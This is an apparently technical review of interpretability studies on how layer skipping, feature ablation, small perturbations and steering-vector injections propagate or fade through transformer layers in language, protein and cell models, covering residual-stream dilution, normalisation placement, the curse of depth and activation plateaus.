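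Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers barely affect one another across token positions. At around layer 40 of 64, a single layer brings in most of the information from earlier positions, and from there on nearly all the earlier layers matter. Skipping layer 5 would therefore have almost no effect on later tokens for about 35 layers, and then a clear one. The effect grows with distance because the residual stream stores the change until a layer uses it.

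### What the maximum can hide

Csordás and colleagues kept the largest ratio because the model might need some late layers only for an occasional deep computation, which an average would hide. Using the largest ratio also strengthens their main negative finding, because a small change at the most affected token in ten problems means that no token in those problems changed much.

The maximum is less helpful for the positive findings. Suppose that skipping one layer changes a later layer's update by 0.9 at one token and by 0.05 at 99 others, which gives a maximum of 0.9 and a mean just under 0.06. Skipping another layer changes the same update by 0.3 at all 100 tokens, so the maximum and mean are both 0.3. The first layer matters three times as much as the second if we use the maximum, but only about a fifth as much if we use the mean.

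The ratio can also be large because its denominator is small. When a later layer normally adds almost nothing, even a tiny response can bring the ratio near 1. Searching more tokens makes such a case more likely, so longer prompts tend to give higher values.

Because the maximum is taken separately for each pair of layers, the values can come from different tokens. The value at layer 20 might come from a comma in one problem and the value at layer 21 from a number in another, so the values for one skipped layer, placed in order, need not follow a single change through the network. The published heat maps also stop at 1, so a response as large as the ordinary update looks the same as one several times larger. The heat maps are good evidence that late layers seldom affect one another, but much weaker evidence about how an early layer's effect rises or falls through later layers.

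### The same experiment on protein models

In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the future-token version on transformers trained on proteins, where each token is usually one amino acid. They tested 26 models from seven families on 40 randomly chosen proteins from the UniRef50 database, and they too kept the maximum.

Two of the families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, are autoregressive. They process a sequence from one end to the other, as most language models do, so "future tokens" has the same meaning for them. The other five fill in hidden tokens using the context on both sides. For these, the researchers hid 15 per cent of the tokens, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where they had not skipped the layer. They did this four times for each protein.

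In most model families, skipping an early or middle layer affected later layers considerably, but skipping a late one did not. This contrast often grew with model size. In the ESM2 family, it was faint at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. At 15 billion, skipping many layers in the second half had little effect on the layers that followed. ProGen3 also showed the contrast, but it did not grow with model size. Siji and colleagues suggest that this is because ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

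All five families of non-autoregressive protein models had a second region of weak effects, in their early layers. The researchers guess that these layers first build up features within each position, which affect other positions little at that stage but strongly later. If so, these models resemble Qwen 3 32B, in which early updates stay in the residual stream until attention spreads them. But the researchers also tested these families differently from ProGen. In ProGen, they removed layer s from an unbroken stretch at the start of the sequence. In the other families, they removed it from scattered positions, and intact neighbours may have supplied much of the same information. This difference in procedure could partly explain the second region, though a similar pattern can arise without it, as it does in Qwen 3 32B, which is autoregressive.

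In ESM3, unlike the other models, skipping layers in the first half has relatively little effect on later layers, and the layers that most affect predictions at other positions lie near the middle. ESM3 can take a protein's three-dimensional structure as input as well as its sequence. To see whether this mattered, the researchers gave it 50 proteins, once as sequence alone and once as structure alone. The two sets of activations were very similar through the first 60 per cent of the layers and then diverged sharply. The researchers suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form, and that most of the work on the task comes afterwards. This is consistent with the weak early effects, but the evidence is a correlation in one model, the only publicly available size of ESM3. DPLM2, which also accepts structure, has no such transition, possibly because it began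 as a sequence-only model.

### Interventions that put the middle layers first

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same ratio on Qwen3-8B-Base and GSM8K problems, with four interventions. In the first, they skipped a layer both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote its answer. In the second, they skipped it only during the prompt and measured the effect on the answer. In the third, they subtracted a layer's update from the input of one later layer at all positions, as in the direct-effect experiment. The fourth was the same subtraction, but only at later generated positions.

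With all four interventions, the largest disturbances tended to come from the middle layers. The researchers report the same broad pattern in Qwen3 4B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. Csordás and colleagues also found that late layers have little effect on what follows. But their results differ on the earliest layers, which belong to the influential half in most of the Llama and Qwen models they tested, including Qwen 3 8B.

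Averaging over tokens may explain some of the disagreement. In the two skipping experiments, Zhang and colleagues average a layer's updates over all positions, as vectors, before they compare the two runs. If skipping a layer moves a later update by 1 in some direction at one token and by 1 in the opposite direction at the next, the average doesn't change. Layers that push all tokens the same way therefore score higher than layers whose effects are just as large but vary between tokens. Early layers deal largely with individual words, so their effects could well vary in this way. But cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because the middle layers still score highest in the subtraction experiments, where the researchers compute the ratio at each position before averaging and so rule out such cancellation.

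During generation, the altered model may also pick a different word from the original. The two runs then continue with different texts, so later differences in their activations come partly from the words. Unless both runs receive the same words, skipping a layer during the prompt will appear to have a larger and longer-lasting effect than the change spreading through the layers would produce alone.

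### Following one small change through every layer

Layer skipping makes a different change at every source layer and measures how later layers respond. Jaca and colleagues used a method closer to the definition of size. They moved the starting vector of a single token a short distance r in various directions and recorded the length of the resulting difference at each layer above. Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 numbers.

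The change grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed at roughly the same length through the middle of the network, and became shorter in the last layers. It followed the same pattern in a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

The late decline is in absolute size, so the responses of the last layers must point partly against the change. Dilution in a growing stream would reduce only the change's relative size. The researchers think the model is settling on its next token at this point, which would make small differences in the input matter less. The curve is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it. In the plateau, the responses neither lengthen nor shorten the change overall, though they may rotate it. If the stream grows with depth here, as it does in the models Csordás and colleagues studied, the change would already be shrinking relative to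 the stream along the plateau.

Jaca and colleagues used Jacobians to measure how much the MLPs stretch a small disturbance. The MLPs stretched it most towards the final layers, even though the change was getting shorter there. One reason for this mismatch is that normalisation divides the stream by its length before it enters the MLP, so the longer the stream, the smaller the disturbance that enters. Another is that their average describes a disturbance in a random direction, and by the last layers the change no longer points in a random direction.

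The researchers also varied r and measured the change in the plateau. They fitted a power law:

size at a given layer = constant × r^p

An exponent p of 1 means that the response is linear, so doubling the change at the start doubles the change at the later layer. The fitted value was 0.993 ± 0.007, at which doubling r multiplies the later change by 1.99. For changes this small, the layers therefore act almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix, the product of the (I + J) terms in the first section. The relation breaks down at the smallest values of r, where rounding errors dominate.

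When the response is linear at every layer, the rise, plateau and fall have the same shape whatever the value of r, and researchers can predict them from derivatives without testing each size separately. But the fit doesn't show that the response stays linear for much larger interventions, such as skipping a layer, which removes its entire update. Even when a single feature was ablated in Pythia-70M, Li's linear prediction was noticeably off after one layer.

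Like a single row of feature counts, the experiment has only one source layer, the very bottom one, so it can't separate the effects of distance and depth. Inserting small changes at layers 5, 10 and 20 could separate the two. If all of those changes shrank in the last few layers, the cause would lie in those layers rather than in the distance travelled.

A change that shrinks in the last layers can still alter the text the model generates. Jaca and colleagues had the model continue slightly different versions of the same prompt, always choosing the most likely token. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical words while a small difference in their activations persisted and sometimes shrank. Eventually one run chose a different token, and the texts then diverged quickly.

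Attention preserved the difference between the runs until their tokens diverged. With attention restricted to a window of intermediate length, the changed prompt fell outside the window before any token differed, and the runs never separated. They did separate when the window was long enough to include the prompt. The size of a change at the top of the network, measured at one token, therefore doesn't fully capture what remains of it, because later tokens can still attend to it in the layers below.

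### Where size and reach agree and where they differ

When a change is made at the bottom of a network, its size and reach follow a similar course. In both cell models, the number of features responding to a layer-0 ablation stays fairly level for several layers and then falls. The size of the small change in the DeepSeek model also stays level for a long stretch and falls late. None of the three shrinks by a fixed share at every layer, as it would under simple decay with distance. The Geneformer count starts to fall about a third of the way up, while the size in the language model holds until near the end. The size also grows rapidly early on, which the counts do not, but the counts don't measure scale.

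For changes made late, the two kinds of measurement seem to contradict each other. Features ablated at layer 15 of Geneformer have the highest counts per later layer, but skipping a late layer of Llama 3.1 70B hardly affects what most later layers add.

Both could be true of the same network, because a feature count includes the carried copy of the change but the layer-skipping ratio does not. If the residual stream simply carries a late change forward for a layer or two, we would expect many features to respond but the layers themselves to respond weakly.

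The studies also differ in their models, their inputs and how much they removed, so this is only one possible explanation. An easy test would be to ablate the same layer-15 features in Geneformer and measure how much the updates of layers 16 and 17 change. If the updates barely change, the high counts come from the carried copy. Large changes would mean that Geneformer's last layers build on one another, which most late layers of Llama do not, although the few exceptions at the top of Llama make this more plausible.

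## Does a change fade because later layers outweigh it?

In dilution, a change keeps its length while the residual stream around it grows. This is the simplest explanation for fading effects because it doesn't require any layer to react to the change. Kendiukhov explains the falling feature counts in Geneformer this way.

### Dilution in pre-norm models

In a pre-norm model, each sublayer receives a copy of the stream that Norm has rescaled to a standard length. Suppose the stream has length 100 at the source layer, and a researcher adds a change of length 10 at a right angle to it. By some later layer the stream has grown to length 800. If no layer has responded, the change still has length 10, but Norm now divides it by a number eight times as large. The sublayer therefore receives an eighth of the change that a sublayer at the source would have received. (A change along the stream's own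 direction disappears at once, because it alters only the length, which Norm removes.)

If the stream's length is multiplied by g at every layer, then after n layers it is g^n times as long as at the source, and

relative size after n layers = g^(−n) × relative size at the source

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured g in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, and found that the stream's length grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, a change that later layers don't alter keeps 64 per cent of its relative size after 10 layers and 21 per cent after 36. Extending the rate to all 48 layers gives 12 per cent.

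In most of the other models tested, the residual stream also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models. In some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the stream shrank over part of the network, so a change that later layers left alone would become a larger share of it there.

The residual stream can also grow much more slowly than exponentially. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers the case where each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. Such vectors are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add up, and after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. A change made after layer 4 would then keep 71 per cent of its relative size over the next four layers, and one made after layer 40 would keep 95 per cent. Both would lose the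 same share if growth were exponential, since only then does dilution depend solely on the number of layers crossed.

Newer measurements confirm the growth in pre-norm models. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that it is nearly exponential. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models of the same width and different depths, and finds that the variance of the last layer's output rises with depth. (The variance of a vector's entries is proportional to its squared length if their mean is near zero.)

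Heimersheim and Turner suggest that growth in the residual stream helps a model replace old information. To cancel a vector exactly, a layer would have to account for how much normalization has rescaled it, whereas outweighing it only requires larger updates. They found that the attention weights in GPT2-XL grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed the MLPs random inputs of a fixed size, the outputs also grew exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43, so much of the growth seems to come from the weights.

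Larger weights in later layers partly make up for dilution. A layer that receives an eighth of the original change, but has weights eight times as large, can produce an update as large as an early layer's, though that update is still only an eighth as large relative to the residual stream.

### When the change grows with the stream

The formula assumes that the growth is new content unrelated to the change. Suppose instead that a layer increases everything already in the stream by 4.5 per cent. The change then grows in proportion to the stream, so its share stays the same.

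Some layers in real models write updates that point partly along the stream. Heimersheim and Turner calculated that the sublayer outputs in GPT2-XL were too short to produce the stream's observed growth if their directions were unrelated to the stream's, so they must point partly along it. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. It was mostly positive near the bottom, largely negative for the rest of the first half, and then turned positive around the middle. They interpret the positive values as layers strengthening features already present.

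If those features include the one a researcher has changed, g^(−n) overstates the dilution. We can't tell from the cosine whether this is the case, because a layer that adds the same fixed vector to every token may lengthen the stream along its existing direction without responding to the change.

### Dilution in post-norm models

A post-norm model rescales the stream itself after each addition. If u is a sublayer's update, the step is

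next h = Norm(h + u)

Let u be r times as long as h and at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras, h + u is √(1 + r²) times as long as h, so Norm must shrink everything in it, including the old content and any change it carries, by 1/√(1 + r²). After n sublayers, an untouched change has kept this fraction of its size:

(1 + r²)^(−n/2)

With r = 0.3, each sublayer leaves 95.8 per cent of the change, so about 23 per cent remains after 34 sublayers. With r = 0.2, 51 per cent would remain, and with r = 0.5, only 2 per cent. The result also depends on the angle between each update and the stream. If each update pointed slightly against the stream, with a cosine of −0.15, an r of 0.3 would leave the stream's length unchanged, and the rescaling would not shrink the change.

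A pre-norm model with the same updates would dilute the change by the same factor relative to the residual stream, but post-norm also reduces the change's absolute size. The equation in the first section, in which a change keeps its length unless a layer responds to it, holds only for pre-norm models, so a shorter change in a post-norm model is not evidence that any layer has counteracted it.

The same shrinkage makes deep post-norm models hard to train. Training relies on gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in an early layer would affect the final output. If each sublayer shrinks the carried copy of that change, the gradient along that route shrinks too. With r = 0.3, about 0.02 per cent of it would remain after 100 layers. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that post-norm gradients grow or decay exponentially with depth, and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) traces the failure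 of deep post-norm models to gradients that vanish along the residual path. That paper's modified design, KEEL, trains at more than 1,000 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at increasing depth. Its ordinary post-norm models diverged in training from 192 layers upwards, while its pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512.

### Geneformer and Llama compared

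Geneformer uses the architecture of BERT, an early language model from Google. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) classifies BERT-Large as post-norm, so Geneformer is very probably post-norm too. scGPT is probably also post-norm, but this is less certain.

A change made at the end of Geneformer's layer 0 passes through 34 sublayers, two per layer, by the end of layer 17. The table compares the feature counts from *Causal Circuit Tracing* with the formula's values for r = 0.3.

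| Source layer | Features responding one layer later | Features responding at layer 17 | Ratio of the counts | Ratio of sizes if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | 58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 191 | 62 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 11 | 223 | 145 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 279 | 336 | 1.20 | 0.92 |

A single value of r, 0.3, brings the formula close to the observed ratio for three of the four source layers, but this is weak evidence for dilution. The value is an illustration that nobody has measured in Geneformer, and the formula predicts the size of a change, which Cohen's d does not measure. The formula also predicts that changes made at layer 0 lose 29 per cent between layers 1 and 5, where the count stays flat, and it predicts a fall for layer 15, where the count rises.

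The position of the normalization step may also help to explain why late interventions have strong effects in Geneformer and weak ones in Llama. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter language models that differ only in this position. In the post-norm model, removing an early layer reduced accuracy only slightly, while removing a later one reduced it more. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first made little difference. They found the same contrast between BERT-Large and three larger pre-norm models. These experiments didn't measure how many features respond to an ablation, but they suggest that a late layer of Geneformer may not behave like a late layer of Llama.

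### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues use the term "curse of depth" for the finding that many late layers of large language models contribute less than expected. They removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B and tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Beyond about the 18th layer, most removals had little effect, which they attribute to pre-norm.

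Their argument starts from the step I + J in the first section, where J is a layer's response to a small change. Because Norm divides the stream by its length, J shrinks as the stream grows. If σ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries, the effect of the first layer's input on the last layer's output is at most

the product, over all layers, of (1 + A/σ + B/σ²)

where A and B are constants. When σ grows, each factor approaches 1 and each layer approaches the identity, which means that it passes on almost exactly what it receives. If the variance σ² grows exponentially, the whole product stays below a fixed limit however many layers the model has, so the late layers together add almost nothing. Heat maps of the Jacobians in LLaMA2-7B show the expected trend, with later layers closer to the identity.

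The paper's abstract says that the variance grows exponentially, but the proof only places the growth between linear and exponential. In the proof, each layer multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + 1/σ. This factor approaches 1 as σ grows, so exponential growth can't last. If the factor were exactly 1 + 1/σ, σ would grow by about ½ per layer, and the variance would grow with the square of the depth. Individual layers would still approach the identity, but their product would no longer have a fixed limit.

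The derivation also assumes random weights of similar size at every layer. In a trained model, larger weights can offset the division by σ. This seems to happen in GPT2-XL, where the sublayer outputs grow roughly in proportion to the stream through much of the network. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs grow more slowly than the stream. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is likely due to weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights.

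Dilution and the curse of depth both start from a growing stream, but they affect a change differently. If the weights grow enough to match the stream, new content steadily dilutes the old, and late layers remain active. If they don't, late layers add little and so dilute little. A change that enters these near-identity layers should reach the output almost intact while hardly affecting what they add. The layer-skipping results for the second half of Llama 3.1 70B fit this second case well.

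### Architectures that change the cause

If stream growth causes effects to fade, a model whose stream grows less should preserve them better. Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies Norm's output at layer l by 1/√l. In their 130-million-parameter model, it reduced the variance at the last of 12 layers from about 175 to about 25. It also improved predictions at every size they tested, up to 7 billion parameters. Removing a late layer from the small model reduced accuracy more with the scaling than without it.

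*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), a later study mainly about models that gain layers during training, also tested LayerNorm Scaling. The method had no clear benefit on the study's three measures of how much models use their later layers. With LayerNorm Scaling, interventions on later layers even had smaller downstream effects than in the standard model.

This result counts against a simple dilution account, but LayerNorm Scaling doesn't test that account cleanly. It slows the stream's growth by scaling down the input to later layers, which also makes those layers less sensitive. The published variance falls from 175 to 25, which makes the stream about 2.6 times shorter, so a change of fixed length becomes a 2.6 times larger share of it. But at layer 12 the method also divides the sublayer's input by √12, or about 3.5, so the change that reaches the weights is about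 a quarter weaker than in the ordinary model. Training can adjust the weights to compensate, so this rough arithmetic doesn't predict the outcome, but it makes the smaller downstream effects less surprising.

Attention Residuals are a more direct remedy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the fixed sum of earlier updates with a weighted one. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

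input to sublayer l = sum over earlier sources i of α(i→l) × s(i)

Here s(i) is an earlier output, and the weights α(i→l) add up to 1. The model sets the weights by normalising each earlier output and comparing it with a vector learned for sublayer l, so a longer output can't gain a larger weight through its length alone. The formula also has no penalty for the distance between layers. If a researcher adds d to s(i) and the weights don't change, sublayer l receives α(i→l) × d directly from that source.

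Chen and colleagues trained a 48-billion-parameter model this way and report more even output sizes across its depth and better results on every task they evaluated. They also introduced a block version that uses fewer computing resources, which *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopts for an 80-billion-parameter model. That model still adds updates in the ordinary way within each block of eight sublayers, then applies the learned weights to the blocks' sums. Even output sizes remove one condition for dilution, but they don't show whether an intervention's effects last longer.

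*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study uses a 28-layer block model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each of its 200 synthetic prompts contains a list of keys with their values, followed by a request for one key's value. Javadov blocked the route from one kind of source to the sublayers, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell.

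Blocking the original token embedding from the MLPs in the first third of the network worsened performance by 6.38. Blocking it in the middle and last thirds had almost no effect, in either the MLPs or the attention sublayers. Older blocks mattered mainly to attention in the last third, where blocking them worsened performance by 1.73. Late layers in this model can thus use old content, but they make little direct use of the oldest content, the token embedding. A growing stream can't be the reason, because the architecture lets these layers give that content any weight.

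The weights were also a poor guide to importance. Averaged over all MLPs, the embedding received a weight of 0.23 and the current block 0.60, yet blocking the embedding hurt performance five times as much. The dilution formula predicts only the change's share of a layer's input, and in this model a source's share is a poor predictor of its effect.

Javadov tested one model on an artificial task, and it chose the right answer from four options 54 per cent of the time. Blocking a direct route also leaves in place whatever earlier layers have copied from the source, so the experiment doesn't track a change from layer to layer. A better test would be to train two matched models, one with ordinary addition and one with Attention Residuals, make the same small change in both, and compare the change's size and reach at every later layer. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

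### What dilution cannot explain

Dilution can't lengthen a change, so it can't explain the rapid early growth that Jaca and colleagues measured. It also can't explain why the direction of a change matters so much. Normalisation shrinks changes in all directions about equally, except along the direction of the stream itself, yet Fernando and Guitchounts found that a handful of directions dominate what reaches the top of Llama 3.1 8B.

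Dilution alone also doesn't explain the rising count for layer 15 of Geneformer. It would make the carried change smaller at layer 17 than at layer 16, so we wouldn't expect more features to respond. Those two layers must either spread the change over more features or make the features' responses more consistent from cell to cell.

Dilution also can't explain the late fall in the change's absolute size that Jaca and colleagues found. Their model is a Qwen model and therefore pre-norm, so the fall can't come from post-norm rescaling, which could produce one by itself.

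## Do later layers correct the change?

Jaca and colleagues found that the change shrinks in late layers, so the outputs of some layers must partly cancel it. Several research groups go further and propose that later layers correct disturbances, returning the residual stream to the values it would have had without the intervention.

Erasure alone doesn't show that later layers correct the change, because a neuron that always opposes a signal also shrinks changes along it. Varying the size of the change helps distinguish correction from this fixed opposition. Fixed opposition removes the same share of a change whatever its size, whereas a correction mechanism that filters out noise should remove small changes more thoroughly and let large ones through.

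### Activation plateaus

The first evidence of such filtering came from experiments that move an activation gradually. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer. They then moved the first prompt's activation to the second's in small steps. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation had moved.

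With unrelated prompts, the final activation barely moved at first, jumped partway through, and then barely moved again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, or stable regions. When two prompts differed only in a similar last word, such as "mist" and "dust", the final activation moved at a nearly steady rate, which the researchers took to mean that both activations lay in the same region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models the movement was almost steady, so models learn the plateaus during training.

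Plateaus are clearest around activations that the model produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found weaker plateaus around random points with the same mean and covariance, and around artificial mixtures of SAE features. An intervention that moves the stream somewhere it does not normally reach may therefore lose some of this protection.

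Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer between the intervention and the measurement flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump, with early layers contributing somewhat more than late ones. Holding the attention outputs constant across all the steps changed little, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same curves, so plateaus don't require the rescaling that causes dilution. However, that version began as an ordinary GPT-2, so its other weights may have taken over whatever normalisation used to do.

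These curves show how far the output has moved as a share of the full distance between the two prompts, so they don't show that a change gets smaller. Suppose two activations lie 10 apart after the first layer and 200 apart at the top. A change of length 1 after the first layer covers a tenth of the distance. If it moves the final activation by 2 per cent of the distance there, the curve looks flat even though the change has grown from 1 to 4. Plateaus are therefore compatible with the early growth that Jaca and colleagues found. They are also compatible with that study's nearly linear response to tiny changes, because even a curve with a sharp jump is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

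### Does the network favour feature directions?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a theory of what plateaus are for. Many researchers assume that models use superposition, which means representing more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly activates others that should be off. The network would have to suppress this interference without suppressing the features themselves, so it should be more sensitive to changes along feature directions than along other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this property feature-specific error correction.

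In the main experiment, they took the activation a at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, at the last token of a five-token prompt, and rotated it by an angle α towards a chosen direction:

a(α) = cos(α) × a + sin(α) × ‖a‖ × u

Here u is the part of the chosen direction at a right angle to a, scaled to length 1. The rotation keeps the activation's length the same, so a change in length can't cause the effect. They measured the size of the resulting change at the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this size passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' largest responses.

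They then rotated the activation towards mixtures of the two directions. Let x and y be the amounts of each direction in the mixture when the plateau breaks, and let x₁ and y₁ be the amounts that break it when each direction acts alone. They fitted the curve

(x / x₁)^p + (y / y₁)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. It is an ordinary ellipse when p is 2, and it bulges towards a rectangle as p rises. (This p is unrelated to the exponent that Jaca and colleagues fitted.)

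If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, the formula implies that an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one direction to break the plateau. This factor is 1 when p = 2, so mixing makes no difference. When p = 2.3, the mixture must be about 5 per cent larger, and this figure approaches 41 per cent as p grows.

The table gives the fitted exponents for Gemma 2 9B.

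| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average difference between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE: decoder directions of the most active features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO: found by searching for the largest downstream effect | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
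| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| PCA: directions along which activations vary most | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. It held with different source layers, measuring layers, thresholds and measures of response.

An exponent above 2 matters because only then can a large set of features all stand out from their mixtures. When p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic formula with no more independent directions than the stream has dimensions. If the model is equally sensitive to all these directions, none stands out. If it is more sensitive to some, mixtures of the features it is most sensitive to will produce a larger response than the individual features it is least sensitive to.

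The random pairs are a strong control because they are averaged in the same way as the contrastive directions and differ only in lacking a shared concept. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The values in language models may therefore be low because the candidate directions only approximate the real features.

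But an effect of about 5 per cent is small, and a high exponent p isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p found ones that didn't otherwise behave like features. The researchers also say that plateaus might reflect a general robustness to disturbance, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface where normal activations lie. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their own findings, so whether plateaus appear in Gemma may depend on the method.

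If feature-specific error correction occurs, it is a poor explanation for why the effects of ablating a feature fade. Under this theory, later layers suppress interference but preserve features, so they should also preserve the removal of a real feature. Correction would mainly affect changes too small to distinguish from noise and the part of an intervention that doesn't match any feature, such as the error in an SAE's decoder direction.

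### Recovery after an injection

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct claim of correction. The researchers added concept vectors, such as those for betrayal or recursion, to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared each later layer with the untouched run. The cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1. The projection of their difference onto the injected direction, which measures how much of the change still points in its original direction, decayed roughly exponentially. The researchers conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

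The example below shows why these two measurements aren't enough to tell whether later layers correct the change. The stream starts with length 100. The injected change has length 50 and is at a right angle to the stream. In the rows with rotation, the change turns by 60 degrees but stays at a right angle to the stream.

| What happens | Cosine between the two streams | Projection on the injected direction | Total size of the change |
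|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the injection | 0.89 | 50 | 50 |
| Dilution: the stream grows to 400 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 |
| Erasure: half of the change disappears | 0.97 | 25 | 25 |
| Rotation: the change turns by 60 degrees | 0.89 | 25 | 50 |
| Dilution and erasure | 1.00 | 25 | 25 |
| Dilution and rotation | 0.99 | 25 | 50 |

Dilution alone restores the cosine but leaves the projection as it was. Erasure lowers both the projection and the total size, and rotation lowers only the projection. When dilution and rotation occur together, the cosine returns towards 1 and the projection falls, exactly as Hahami and colleagues report, even though no layer has erased anything. Llama is a pre-norm model whose stream grows with depth, so some dilution is almost certain. (The table applies only to pre-norm models, because post-norm rescaling also shortens the change.)

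The total size would decide between the last two rows. Hahami and colleagues list the ratio of the two streams' lengths among their metrics, but their figure shows only the cosine and the projection. If c is the cosine and ρ is the length of the changed stream divided by that of the untouched one, the relative size of the change is

√(1 + ρ² − 2ρc)

Multiplying this by the length of the untouched stream gives the total size, so the missing test needs no new experiment.

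Another of their results suggests that much of the disturbance remains in some form. They injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. The answer read out with the logit lens was correct in 28 per cent of cases at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20, where chance was 20 per cent. The injection's effect on the answer therefore grew over many of the layers where the researchers describe the stream as recovering. Attention had carried information about the injection to the last token, where a projection onto the original direction might not detect it.

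Hahami and colleagues also use recovery to explain why the model can't locate vectors injected in late layers. But a vector injected at layer 20 passes through far fewer layers than one injected at layer 2, so steady recovery should weaken it less before the output. Their other explanation, that too few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer, is more convincing. The late injections were also weaker relative to the residual stream, because the stream grew from layer to layer while the researchers tested the same range of vector lengths at every layer.

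Some steering methods assume that later layers correct the change. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) adds vectors at several layers, partly to stop the residual stream from returning to its usual course between them. Adding more vectors could also help if the first one had only been diluted or changed direction, so the success of such methods isn't evidence that later layers erase it.

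Cosines can also mislead in the other direction, when researchers treat a rise in similarity to a concept as evidence that the model has taken up an injected vector. Adding the vector automatically raises the similarity, and Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, separated this part of the rise from the part due to the model's response. At the injection layer, the automatic part was 123 per cent of the total rise, so the response must have slightly reduced the similarity. Five layers later, the response accounted for the whole rise.

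### Correcting a signal the model can compute again

Correction is easier to understand when the network has another way to find the right value. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start with a row of mask tokens and replace them with words over several steps, in no fixed order. Nothing in the input states how far the process has gone, but the share of masks already replaced measures progress. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, at each layer to estimate this share from a single token's activation.

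The intervention changed the signal by subtracting the average activation for the current stage and adding the average for another stage. At layer 29 of the 32-layer model LLaDA, moving the signal towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, and moving it towards an earlier stage made the model less confident. In the early layers, the same kind of intervention usually had little more effect than adding a random vector of equal length.

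The researchers then made the change at layer 6 and tracked the probes' estimates through the later layers. By the final blocks, the estimates were almost the same as in the run without the change. Only extreme targets, such as the stage at which no masks remain, left a lasting difference. The researchers conclude that the model computes the signal several times and so can correct an early error. This is plausible because the intervention doesn't alter the masks in the input, and later layers could use the information about them again.

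Their data could have other explanations, because a probe's estimate doesn't measure the size of the change. The average activations for different stages may lie further apart in late layers. If so, an early change that stayed the same size would shift the later estimates less, through dilution alone. A probe could also miss a change that had rotated into a direction it doesn't use. It is less likely to miss a change that the stream simply carries forward, since most layers of LLaDA represent the stage in similar directions. The last layer is an exception, because its representation is almost at a right angle to the others.

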